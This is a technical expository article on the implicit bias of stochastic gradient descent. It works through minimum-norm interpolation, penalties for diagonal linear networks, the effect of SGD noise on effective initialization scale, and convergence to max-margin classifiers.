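# The inductive bias of stochastic gradient descent and whether it has a closed-form description

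## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

The inductive bias of a learning procedure is whatever makes it arrive at one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. Every learning procedure has one, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine what to do with all other inputs. The bias is puzzling in neural networks because a modern network usually has enough adjustable parameters to fit its training data in many different ways, and Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out that most of them do badly on new data. Yet the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), tends to find ones that do well. Whether this tendency can be written as a formula depends a good deal on what counts as a formula.

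### The vocabulary

A network computes a function $f(x; w)$ of an input $x$, where the vector $w$ collects its weights, also known as parameters. The training loss measures how badly the network fits its $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$. With the square loss it is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w), \qquad \ell_i(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x_i; w) - y_i\big)^2 .$$

An overparameterised network has more weights than training examples. Its loss usually reaches zero in many places, and any $w$ with $L(w) = 0$ is an interpolating solution: it fits every example exactly. With $m$ weights and $n$ examples, as Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, note, these solutions typically form a surface of dimension $m - n$. A network with a million weights and fifty thousand examples therefore has some 950,000 independent directions in which its weights can move without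 disturbing the fit. (The losses common in classification never quite reach zero. The weights grow without limit instead, and one asks in which direction.)

Gradient descent starts from some initial $w_0$, usually random, and repeatedly steps downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t).$$

The factor $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. SGD replaces the full gradient with an average over a minibatch $S_t$ of $B$ examples, drawn afresh at random for each step:

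$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i \in S_t} \nabla \ell_i(w_t).$$

Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, is described by the differential equation $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$. Theorists prove many of their results for gradient flow because it is easier to analyse, and then have to argue that these results carry over to the finite steps of real training.

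In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. When they replaced every training label with a random one, the networks still fit the training set perfectly or nearly so. One small convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about the same as guessing, after training on the random ones.

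The network had the capacity to memorise the training set, so neither its size nor its perfect training score can explain the 85.75% test accuracy. That run also used no explicit penalty, which means something else in the setup must favour fits that generalise.

Inductive bias has more than one source. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists the explicit ones: Bayesian priors, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the translation invariance that designers build into convolutional networks. Implicit bias, which some papers call implicit regularization, is the part of inductive bias that comes from the training procedure rather than from an explicit penalty. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a fully connected network with three hidden layers also fit the CIFAR10 training set perfectly using SGD without explicit penalties,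 but it scored only 52.39% on the test set, 33 points below the convolutional network. That gap comes mostly from the architecture. A correct formula for what SGD does to the weights could therefore leave the gap unexplained, unless it also covered how the architecture turns weights into functions.

### One data point, worked in full

The simplest case that shows an implicit bias has one example and two weights. Take $x = (1, 2)$, $y = 5$ and the linear model $f(x; w) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The interpolating solutions are all the points on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, such as $(5, 0)$, $(3, 1)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 2.5)$. The loss is the same at all of them. Its matrix of second derivatives is also the same everywhere, so no solution is in a flatter region than another.

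The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L(w) = (w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\,(1, 2).$$

The bracket is a number, the current prediction error, so the gradient is always a multiple of $x$ and every step of gradient descent moves the weights along the direction $(1, 2)$. From $w_0 = (0, 0)$ the weights can only reach points of the form $(c, 2c)$. These fit the data when $c + 4c = 5$, so $c = 1$ and training ends at $(1, 2)$. From $w_0 = (3, -1)$ the weights can only reach points of the form $(3 + c, -1 + 2c)$. These fit the data when $1 + 5c = 5$, so $c = 0.8$ and training ends at $(3.8, 0.6)$.

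The direction $(1, 2)$ is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so gradient descent ends at the point on that line nearest its starting point. From the origin, the nearest point is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, $(1, 2)$, which has length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, compared with 2.5 for $(0, 2.5)$ and 5 for $(5, 0)$. From $(3, -1)$, the endpoint has length about 3.85, which is well above the minimum, but it is still the exact fit closest to the start.

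The step size doesn't affect the final weights when training converges. Each step multiplies the prediction error by $1 - 5\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weights go from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 1)$ to $(0.75, 1.5)$ and gradually approach $(1, 2)$. With $\eta = 0.3$, they overshoot to $(1.5, 3)$, return to $(0.75, 1.5)$ and converge to the same point. Above $\eta = 0.4$, the error grows at every step and training diverges.

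The two endpoints give the same prediction on $x$ but different predictions elsewhere, and these differences show the bias. On the new input $(2, -1)$, which is perpendicular to $x$, the solution $(1, 2)$ predicts 0 and the solution $(3.8, 0.6)$ predicts 7. These are exactly the predictions the two models made before training, because the data carried no information about this direction and gradient descent did not change the weights along it.

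### Many data points and random minibatches

With $n$ examples, the gradient of each $\ell_i$ is a multiple of its own $x_i$, so any minibatch gradient is a weighted sum of inputs. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the weights stay in the flat space that passes through $w_0$ and runs along the $x_i$, and that the only interpolating solution in that space is the one nearest to $w_0$. If SGD reaches an exact fit, it reaches this one, whatever the minibatch size or sequence of steps. If $w_0 = 0$, the same holds with momentum, the common variant in which each step carries over part of the last.

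From zero the endpoint even has a formula in the schoolbook sense. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and suppose those rows are linearly independent. Then, as *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) records, training ends at

$$w = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y ,$$

and one can compute it without training anything. For the single data point above, $XX^\top = 5$ and the formula returns $(1, 2)$.

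That leaves the condition "if SGD reaches an exact fit". Azizan and Hassibi settle it with a short identity. Let SGD process one example $(x, y)$ at a time, let $e = y - x^\top w_t$ be its error on that example, and let $w$ be any interpolating solution. Expanding the square gives

$$\|w - w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w - w_t\|^2 - \eta\,(2 - \eta\|x\|^2)\,e^2 .$$

If $\eta$ is below $2/\|x_i\|^2$ for every example, the last term can only shrink the distance. A squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the errors must shrink to zero, and training converges to an exact fit. Because the last term does not contain $w$, each step reduces the squared distance to every interpolating solution by the same amount. In the worked example, moving from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$ lowers the squared distance to $(1, 2)$ from 5 to 0, to $(3, 1)$ from 10 to 5 and to $(5, 0)$ from 25 to 20. The random order of the examples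 therefore cannot change how the solutions rank by distance, and the solution nearest at the start is still nearest at the end.

Part of this argument holds well beyond linear regression. *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime* (Galli, Parletta and Paudice, 2026) considers convex losses that all share a minimiser and whose gradients change at a rate of at most $L$ (a constant here, not the loss). SGD with a constant step below $2/L$ then never moves farther from that minimiser, and with probability at least $1-\beta$, the excess loss of the averaged weights after $n$ steps is of order $\log(1/\beta)/n$. But the paper's inequality gives only a lower bound on how much the distance shrinks, and the true amount may differ between minimisers, so the result does not identify which one SGD approaches. Proving that requires the exact change in distance, which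 the square loss provides, or at least gradients confined to the span of the inputs.

A formula for SGD's endpoint also requires that some weights fit every example exactly. Suppose the data contain $x = (1, 2)$ twice, once with the label 5 and once with the label 7. No weights fit both, so at least one example always has a nonzero gradient, and SGD with a fixed step size never settles at an endpoint.

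With other algorithms, the step size can change which solution is reached. Gunasekar and colleagues tested natural gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by a matrix that depends on the current weights. On one data point with the same input, $(1, 2)$, and from one fixed start, different step sizes led to different exact fits. The result for plain gradient descent also depends on the parametrisation. If each coefficient of the linear model is a product of trainable weights, gradient descent on the same data point is no longer guaranteed to end at the nearest solution.

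A correct formula for the endpoint does not by itself explain why the endpoint is good. Zhang and colleagues applied the minimum-norm solution to the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, replacing $XX^\top$ with a matrix of similarities between images. The solution had a test error of 1.2% and a norm of about 220. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the error halved to 0.6% while the norm rose to 390. The minimum-norm criterion selects one of the solutions that fit the data in a given representation, but using the norm to choose between these two representations would have favored the one with the higher test error.

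### Four things that "closed form" can mean

Linear regression is unusual in that one can write down nearly everything about it. For neural networks, researchers have had to settle for less complete descriptions, which take different forms. Researchers who claim to have characterised the bias of SGD may have derived a penalty, a modified loss, a probability distribution or a differential equation, and one judges the claim by asking which.

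A penalty is the most demanding kind of answer. It is a function $R$ of the weights such that training, whenever it reaches zero loss, ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest $R$. For linear regression, $R(w) = \|w - w_0\|$, where $w_0$ is the initial weights. Vardi and Shamir (2020) observe in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that if $R$ may depend on the training set without restriction, one can set it to 0 at whatever weights training returns and to 1 everywhere else. This $R$ is always correct but contains no information. The interesting penalties are therefore either data-independent, meaning the same function for every training set, or dependent on the data in a simple way that one can state before training. Whether such a penalty exists is a mathematical question, and for some very small networks the answer is no. Where one does exist, it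 describes only where training ends, not the path the weights take or how long training lasts.

A modified loss describes the path of training by adding a correction to $L$, so that gradient flow on the sum follows the discrete updates more closely than gradient flow on $L$ does. In the worked example, the match can be exact at $\eta = 0.1$. Each step of gradient descent halves the error, and gradient flow on $1.386\,L$, run for a time of 0.1 per step, halves it too, so the smooth path passes through every discrete point. At $\eta = 0.3$ rescaling the loss no longer works, because the discrete steps jump back and forth across the line of solutions, while gradient flow on a rescaled loss slows down as it nears the line and never crosses it. For real networks the correction is an approximation for small steps. A modified loss is also a different kind of answer from a penalty, because finding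 where the flow ends still requires following it.

Because SGD's initial weights and minibatches are random, one can ask how often it reaches each solution over many runs, and the answer is a probability distribution. If the two initial weights in the worked example are independent standard normal draws, the endpoint is normally distributed along the line of solutions, centred on $(1, 2)$ with standard deviation 1. When no exact fit exists and SGD never comes to rest, a distribution over the weights is the natural answer to seek. A distribution can be less informative than a penalty about a single run, but more informative about what a practitioner should expect before starting one.

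The weakest answer is a differential equation that still has to be solved. Gradient flow on the single data point has the explicit solution $w(t) = w_\infty + e^{-5t}(w_0 - w_\infty)$, where $w_\infty$ is the endpoint found above. For most networks, no explicit solution is known, and the equation just restates the training procedure more neatly.

It is not always clear whether a result counts as a penalty. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) models SGD on a linear model with coefficients $w_+^2 - w_-^2$ by a differential equation with a noise term, and derives an explicit penalty that the endpoint minimises. The penalty contains a parameter whose value depends on the training loss summed over the entire run. It therefore has a closed form, but evaluating it requires training the model first or bounding that sum by other means.

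## Exact penalties for linear models built from products of weights

Ordinary linear regression trains its coefficients directly. A diagonal linear network makes predictions of the same form, $w^\top x$, but builds each coefficient out of trainable weights. In the version that most papers study,

$$w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2 ,$$

and training adjusts $u$ and $v$. Both models can represent every linear function and nothing else, so they differ only in which exact fit training reaches. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found a closed-form penalty for this network, valid for gradient flow from $u_i = v_i = \alpha$. All the coefficients start at zero whatever the value of $\alpha$, so one might expect $\alpha$ not to matter. In fact it determines which norm training minimises.

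### From gradient flow to mirror descent

Let $g_i = \partial L/\partial w_i$ be the slope of the loss in the $i$-th coefficient. As in ordinary regression, $g$ is a weighted sum of the training inputs, $g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j x_j$, where $e_j$ is the prediction on example $j$ minus its label. The chain rule gives the motion of the trainable weights:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -2u_i g_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = +2v_i g_i .$$

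When $u_i$ shrinks by some percentage, $v_i$ grows at the same rate, so the product $u_i v_i$ keeps its starting value $\alpha^2$ throughout training. This conserved quantity makes the rest possible. Since $(u_i^2 + v_i^2)^2 = w_i^2 + 4u_i^2v_i^2$, one can write the motion of the coefficient without mentioning $u$ or $v$ at all:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -4\sqrt{w_i^2 + 4\alpha^4}\; g_i .$$

In ordinary regression the right-hand side would be just $-g_i$. The extra factor makes large coefficients change faster than small ones. If $\alpha^2$ is much larger than the coefficients, the factor is nearly constant and this effect is small. If $\alpha^2$ is tiny, a coefficient that becomes larger than the others early in training then grows faster than they do, which widens the gap.

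Dividing both sides by the square root turns the left-hand side into the derivative of a known function:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{2\alpha^2}\right) = -4 g_i .$$

This is the continuous form of mirror descent, an algorithm that computes the gradient of the loss at $w$ but applies the step to $\nabla Q(w)$, where $Q$ is some convex function. With $Q(w) = \tfrac12\|w\|^2$, the transformed point is $w$ itself and mirror descent is ordinary gradient descent. Here the transformation is the arcsinh, and integrating it gives the function of Woodworth and colleagues:

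$$Q_\alpha(w) = \sum_i \alpha^2\, q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac z2\right).$$

Training finds the exact fit that minimises $Q_\alpha$, as a short argument shows. At the start $w = 0$ and $\nabla Q_\alpha = 0$. Every later change in $\nabla Q_\alpha$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so at the end $\nabla Q_\alpha(w_\infty) = \sum_j \nu_j x_j$ for some numbers $\nu_j$. Any other exact fit makes the same predictions on the training inputs, so it differs from $w_\infty$ by a vector perpendicular to every $x_j$, and hence to $\nabla Q_\alpha(w_\infty)$. Because $Q_\alpha$ is convex, moving perpendicular to its gradient cannot lower it. The $\nu_j$ depend on the whole run, but the proof doesn't use their values. It holds only if the flow reaches an exact fit, which Woodworth and colleagues assume.

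### How the starting scale picks the norm

For small $z$, $q(z)$ is close to $z^2/4$, so with a large $\alpha$ the penalty is approximately proportional to $\sum_i w_i^2$, and training finds the same minimum-norm solution as ordinary regression. For large $|z|$, $q(z)$ grows like $|z|\log|z|$. Dividing the penalty by the constant $\log(1/\alpha^2)$ doesn't move its minimum, and the result tends to $\sum_i |w_i|$ as $\alpha$ goes to zero. Minimising a sum of absolute values tends to give sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero. Woodworth and colleagues call the large-$\alpha$ end the kernel regime and the small-$\alpha$ end the rich regime.

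On the single data point $x = (1,2)$, $y = 5$, the condition $\nabla Q_\alpha(w) = \nu x$ becomes $w_1 = 2\alpha^2\sinh\nu$ and $w_2 = 2\alpha^2\sinh 2\nu$, and the requirement $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fixes $\nu$. Solving for a few values of $\alpha$ gives:

| $\alpha$ | Endpoint $(w_1, w_2)$ | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 3 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.24 | 2.96 |
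| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| tending to 0 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On the new input $(2, -1)$, the model at the first endpoint predicts 0 and the model at the last predicts $-2.5$. Every row has the same architecture, data and initial function.

In this example $\alpha = 0.01$ is already small enough to give a nearly sparse answer, but only because the second entry of $x$ is twice the first. With $x = (1, 1.1)$ and $y = 1.1$, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values is $(0, 1)$, but gradient flow from $\alpha = 0.01$ ends at about $(0.32, 0.71)$. Getting $w_1$ down to 0.01 would require an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-11}$. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, in general, a polynomially large $\alpha$ is enough to come close to the smallest Euclidean norm, while coming close to the smallest sum of absolute values can require an exponentially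 small one. A very small $\alpha$ also slows training, because the gradient vanishes at $u = v = 0$ and the weights take a long time to move away from that point. At practical scales, both limiting norms can therefore be inaccurate, so the full formula for $Q_\alpha$ is useful.

The choice of $\alpha$ can decide whether the model generalises. Suppose only $r$ of $d$ true coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are Gaussian. Then on the order of $r\log d$ examples are enough for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values to do well, while the one with the smallest Euclidean norm needs on the order of $d$. This advantage depends on sparsity, so there would be no reason to prefer a small $\alpha$ if all the true coefficients were of similar size.

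In ordinary regression, gradient flow chooses the exact fit whose weights are nearest to their starting values. Even in this very simple network, it follows a different rule. Woodworth and colleagues derived the penalty that would result from choosing the exact fit with the nearest $u$ and $v$, and it differs from $Q_\alpha$. The two penalties have the same two limits, but the distance-based one approaches the sum of absolute values much faster as $\alpha$ shrinks.

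### Depth, width and the shape of the start

The derivation extends to $w_i = u_i^D - v_i^D$ for any depth $D \geq 3$. The penalty has the same form, with $\alpha^D$ in place of $\alpha^2$ and a function $q_D$ in place of $q$. To obtain $q_D$, one inverts

$$h_D(z) = (1-z)^{-D/(D-2)} - (1+z)^{-D/(D-2)}$$

and integrates the result. That is less tidy than the formula for $D = 2$, but it is still a fixed function of one variable that one can tabulate before seeing any data.

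The two limits are the same at every depth. This is a little surprising, because an explicit penalty on the squared size of the weights would favour sparsity more strongly as the network got deeper. Depth does change how small the initialization has to be. In the example with $x = (1, 1.1)$, setting $\alpha^D = 10^{-4}$ gives a $w_1$ of 0.32 with two layers but about 0.04 with three. For $D \geq 3$, $\alpha$ only needs to be polynomially small.

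Making the network wider weakens the bias toward sparse solutions. Suppose each coefficient is a sum of $k$ products, $w_i = \sum_j u_{ij}v_{ij}$, where $k$ is the width and the random initial weights have typical size $\alpha$. For very large $k$, provided that the initial coefficients shrink to zero as $k$ grows, Woodworth and colleagues obtain the same penalty with $\alpha^2$ replaced by $k\alpha^2/2$. With $k = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the initial coefficients are about 0.01, but the value that replaces $\alpha^2$ is 0.5. A wide network can therefore start with tiny weights and near-zero output and still behave much like ordinary regression.

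The endpoint also depends on the shape of the initialization, meaning the relative sizes of the initial weights. If coefficient $i$ starts from its own scale $\alpha_i$, then $\alpha_i$ replaces $\alpha$ in the $i$-th term of the penalty. At large scales the penalty becomes $\sum_i w_i^2/\alpha_i^2$, up to a constant, so the shape matters a good deal. On the data point $x = (1,2)$, $y = 5$, making $\alpha_1$ twice $\alpha_2$ moves the large-scale endpoint from $(1, 2)$ to $(2.5, 1.25)$. If all the scales then shrink together with their ratios fixed, the endpoint tends to $(0, 2.5)$, as it does when the scales are equal.

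The shape of the initialisation also includes the balance between the two layers, which a model built from squared weights cannot vary. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) gives the layers separate weights, so that each coefficient is a difference of two products, $u_iv_i - u_i'v_i'$, which start out equal. Gradient flow again minimises an arcsinh-type penalty, but this penalty depends on the initial weights only through $u_i^2 + v_i^2$, which replaces $2\alpha^2$. Two initialisations with the same product can therefore lead to different solutions. With $u_i = v_i = 0.1$, training on the same data point ends at $(0.16, 2.42)$. With $u_i = 1$ and $v_i = 0.01$, the product is still 0.01, but training ends at $(0.81, 2.09)$. Balanced layers give the sparser solution, and the paper proves that balance speeds up the approach to the sparse limit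 as the overall scale shrinks.

### What minibatches and finite steps change

So far the steps have been infinitely small. In one step of SGD on the original model, with minibatch slope $\hat g_i$,

$$u_i \to u_i(1 - 2\eta \hat g_i), \qquad v_i \to v_i(1 + 2\eta \hat g_i), \qquad u_iv_i \to u_iv_i\,(1 - 4\eta^2 \hat g_i^2).$$

The product that gradient flow conserves, $\alpha^2$, now shrinks slightly at every step where the slope is not zero, so the run behaves as though it had started from a smaller $\alpha$. Full-batch gradient descent has the same effect, but minibatch noise strengthens it by adding to the squared slopes.

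Pesme and colleagues make this exact for their continuous model of SGD. The noisy flow ends at the minimiser of the same penalty, with $\alpha$ replaced by an effective scale for each coefficient:

$$\alpha_{i,\infty} = \alpha_i \exp\!\left(-2\eta\, m_i \int_0^\infty L(w(s))\,ds\right),$$

where $m_i$ is the mean of the squared $i$-th input over the training set and $L$ is, in their scaling, a quarter of the mean squared error. The proof works because the noise, like the gradient, pushes $\nabla Q$ only along weighted sums of the inputs. Noise of equal strength in all directions would break the argument. Unlike Woodworth and colleagues, they also prove that the flow reaches an exact fit, with high probability and for a small enough constant step size.

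The integral is the area under the training-loss curve, so a run whose loss falls more slowly ends with a smaller effective scale and, typically, a sparser solution. The curve depends on the order in which examples are drawn, so two runs that start from the same weights but use different orders minimise slightly different penalties. The formula therefore cannot be evaluated before training.

One can still predict the exponent's order of magnitude before training, though not its value. Let $S$ be the smallest sum of absolute values among exact fits, which can be computed from the data alone. Pesme and colleagues show that, for small $\alpha$, the integral very probably lies between two constant multiples of $S\log(S/\alpha^2)$.

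They tested the formula on a regression problem with 100 coefficients, five of them nonzero, and 40 examples. When both methods started from $\alpha = 0.01$, SGD's solution generalised better than that of full-batch gradient descent. They then computed the effective scales from the recorded SGD losses and ran gradient descent from those scales, without minibatches, and it converged to the same point as SGD. This is good evidence that the continuous model describes discrete SGD well on this problem, since the gradient descent run used only the integral from the SGD run. According to the formula, adding artificial noise to the labels should increase the integral and make the solution even sparser. Adding noise helped in their experiments, although too much of it slows training or stops it from converging.

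Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, analyze the discrete steps instead of a continuous model, at any depth. For gradient descent on $w_i = u_i^D - v_i^D$ with sufficiently small steps, they prove that the weights converge to the point that gradient flow would have reached from a slightly shifted start. The shift depends on every gradient along the run, so this formula too can be fully specified only after training. But the size of the shift is at most proportional to the largest step size, with a constant that depends on the data, the depth and the start. Their theorem for SGD covers only $w_i = u_i^D$, which cannot represent negative coefficients, although they expect the extension to negative coefficients to be routine.

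In their experiments, which used 20 examples and 100 coefficients, three of them nonzero, the shift did grow linearly with the step size, but its practical effect was small. Their bound on how far the endpoint is from minimising a weighted sum of absolute values changed far more with the starting scale than with the step size.

Pesme and colleagues present the smaller effective scale as a systematic benefit for sparsity, whereas Bartolomaeus and Rauhut write that the effect of finite steps is "not directly promoting sparse solutions". The difference seems to depend on which coefficients have their scales reduced. When all the scales are small, the penalty is roughly $\sum_i |w_i|\log(1/\alpha_i^2)$, so reducing one $\alpha_i$ increases the penalty on that coefficient relative to the others. Pesme and colleagues model the noise as equally strong on every example, and their inputs all have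 the same typical size, so every scale falls by about the same factor and the penalty moves closer to the plain sum of absolute values. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut keep the actual squared slopes, which are largest for the coefficients that move most, so the penalty increases on the coefficients that a sparse solution needs. Discrete SGD has both effects, and the balance between them presumably depends on how large the minibatch noise is compared with the average gradient.

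### When no such penalty comes out

For other linear networks one can still write the motion of the coefficients as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(w),$$

with some matrix $H$. This is mirror descent only if $H$ depends on $w$ alone and is the matrix of second derivatives of some function $Q$. Azulay and colleagues stress how special that is. It requires

$$\frac{\partial H_{ij}}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\partial H_{ik}}{\partial w_j} \quad\text{for all } i, j, k,$$

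and most matrix-valued functions fail the test. In a diagonal network $H$ is diagonal, and each entry depends only on its own coefficient, so the condition holds automatically.

Gradient flow is mirror descent if the parametrisation is commuting. This means that, for every pair of coefficients $w_i$ and $w_j$, moving the weights a little in the direction that raises $w_i$ fastest and then in the direction that raises $w_j$ fastest gives the same result as making the two moves in the opposite order. Diagonal networks commute because each coefficient has its own weights.

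The simplest network that fails is a rank-one linear network with a single hidden unit, $w_i = a\,u_i$, in which all the coefficients share the outer weight $a$. Raising $w_1$ changes $a$, which changes how $w_2$ responds. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -a\,g, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -u^\top g .$$

Suppose $u$ starts at zero and $a$ at any positive value. Then $u$ is always a weighted sum of the inputs, and so is $w = au$, so training ends at the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. On the data point $x = (1,2)$, $y = 5$, that fit is $(1, 2)$, however small the initial $a$ is. A diagonal network with a tiny start ends at $(0, 2.5)$. Both models are two-layer linear networks whose coefficients are products of two weights, but training favors different solutions because the first model shares the weight $a$ across its coefficients. Small initial weights therefore don't generally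 lead to sparse coefficients, even though they do in diagonal networks. Azulay and colleagues prove the corresponding result for fully connected two-layer linear networks, where training favors the smallest Euclidean norm as the initial weights shrink to zero.

Their method multiplies $H$ by a positive function of $w$. This changes the flow's speed but not its path, and sometimes the product passes the test that $H$ alone fails. For a single hidden unit with $a^2 = \|u\|^2$, multiplying by $\sqrt{\|w\|}$ works and gives the penalty $\|w\|^{3/2}$, which has the same minimiser as the Euclidean norm.

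Other starts can still have a computable endpoint. Gradient flow on the single unit conserves $a^2 - \|u\|^2$. If $a_0 > \|u_0\|$, then $a$ never changes sign, and when training reaches an exact fit it is the one nearest to $a_\infty u_0$, where

$$a_\infty^2 = \tfrac12\left(c + \sqrt{c^2 + 4m^2}\right), \qquad c = a_0^2 - \|u_0\|^2 + p^2 .$$

Here $m$ is the norm of the minimum-norm solution and $p$ is the length of the part of $u_0$ perpendicular to all the inputs. From $a_0 = 1$ and $u_0 = (0.4, -0.2)$, training on the same data point ends at about $(1.67, 1.67)$. The formula gives the endpoint exactly without training, but the reference point $a_\infty u_0$ changes with the data, so the formula does not provide a single distance function for every training set.

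All these derivations use the model's linearity in its inputs, which guarantees that the accumulated gradient is a weighted sum of the fixed vectors $x_j$. The derivations therefore don't require knowing the coefficients in the sum. In a network with nonlinear units, the vectors that replace the $x_j$ usually change during training, and the accumulated sum can leave any space specified in advance. Azulay and colleagues do handle one nonlinear case, a single leaky ReLU neuron, which passes positive inputs unchanged and scales down negative ones.

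The derivations also require a quantity that training either conserves or changes in a trackable way, such as $\alpha$, which shrinks under SGD. Without one, two networks with identical coefficients could have different hidden weights, and training could then change their coefficients differently, so no function of the coefficients alone could describe both. When full matrices replace the diagonal ones, the model is still linear in its inputs, but Woodworth and colleagues could prove the corresponding penalty only for data matrices that commute.

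## Exact results in three limits: long training, great width and many inputs

For most nonlinear networks, nobody has an exact description of which solution training reaches. Exact results become possible when the training time, the number of hidden units or the number of inputs goes to infinity, because part of what makes training complicated then averages out or disappears. The three limits give quite different kinds of answer.

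### Long training and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = y f(x;w)$ and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A positive $z$ means a correct answer. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers this loss, so the weights grow forever and only their direction affects the classification. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent drives this direction to that of

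$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i .$$

This is the maximum-margin separator, the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The data only need to be linearly separable, meaning some linear model classifies every example correctly.

A small case has an exact solution. Take two examples with label $+1$, at $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and replace the logistic loss with $e^{-z}$, which is almost the same when $z$ is large. Gradient flow on the summed loss gives $dw_1/dt = e^{-w_1}$ and $dw_2/dt = 2e^{-2w_2}$. Starting from zero,

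$$w_1 = \log(1+t), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac12\log(1+4t).$$

Here $\hat w = (1, \tfrac12)$, and for large $t$ the weights are $\hat w \log t$ plus a constant. The ratio $w_2/w_1$ should therefore tend to 0.5, and it does so very slowly:

| Time $t$ | Training loss | $w_2/w_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $1.2\times10^{-3}$ | 0.600 |
| $10^6$ | $1.25\times10^{-6}$ | 0.550 |
| $10^{12}$ | $1.25\times10^{-12}$ | 0.525 |

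The logarithm appears because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the weights grow. This exponential decay also determines the direction. Suppose the data also contain a positive example at $(3,3)$. Under $\hat w$ its margin is 4.5, compared with 1 for the other two, so its gradient shrinks like $t^{-4.5}$ while theirs shrink like $t^{-1}$. In the long run, only the examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors, move the weights. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of nonnegative multiples of the support vectors, which is enough to identify $\hat w$ because the margin problem is convex.

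The starting point affects only the constant, which becomes negligible relative to $\log t$. With the square loss, by contrast, the starting point determines which exact fit training reaches. The step size doesn't matter either, as long as it is small enough for convergence. Soudry and colleagues saw the same limit in experiments with SGD and cite a later proof.

For almost every dataset, the error in the direction falls like $1/\log t$, while the loss falls like $1/t$. Halving the error in direction therefore requires squaring the training time. The theorem also implies that the loss on held-out data will rise, because growing weights increase the loss on every example that is still misclassified. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.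 But nearly all of that improvement came before the training error reached zero. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 the validation error fell only from 8.92% to 8.9%, so the experiment is weak evidence that the extra margin helps.

### Margins in deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Networks of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, and $L$ is then the number of layers. The natural quantity to follow is the normalised margin,

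$$\bar\gamma(w) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i f(x_i;w)}{\|w\|^L} .$$

They proved that once the training loss is low enough that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of $\bar\gamma$ never decreases under gradient flow, and the gap between the smoothed version and $\bar\gamma$ shrinks to zero. The norm of the weights grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, so it grows more slowly in deeper networks. In their experiments on MNIST, the normalised margin of a convolutional network was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant step size. Raising the step size as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012.

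Lyu and Li also showed that any direction the weights approach is a stationary point (a KKT point) of the problem of minimising $\|w\|^2$ subject to $y_i f(x_i;w) \ge 1$. Ji and Telgarsky proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) that the direction does converge. A stationary point is always the best solution for a linear model, but it need not be for a deep network, because the constraints are not convex.

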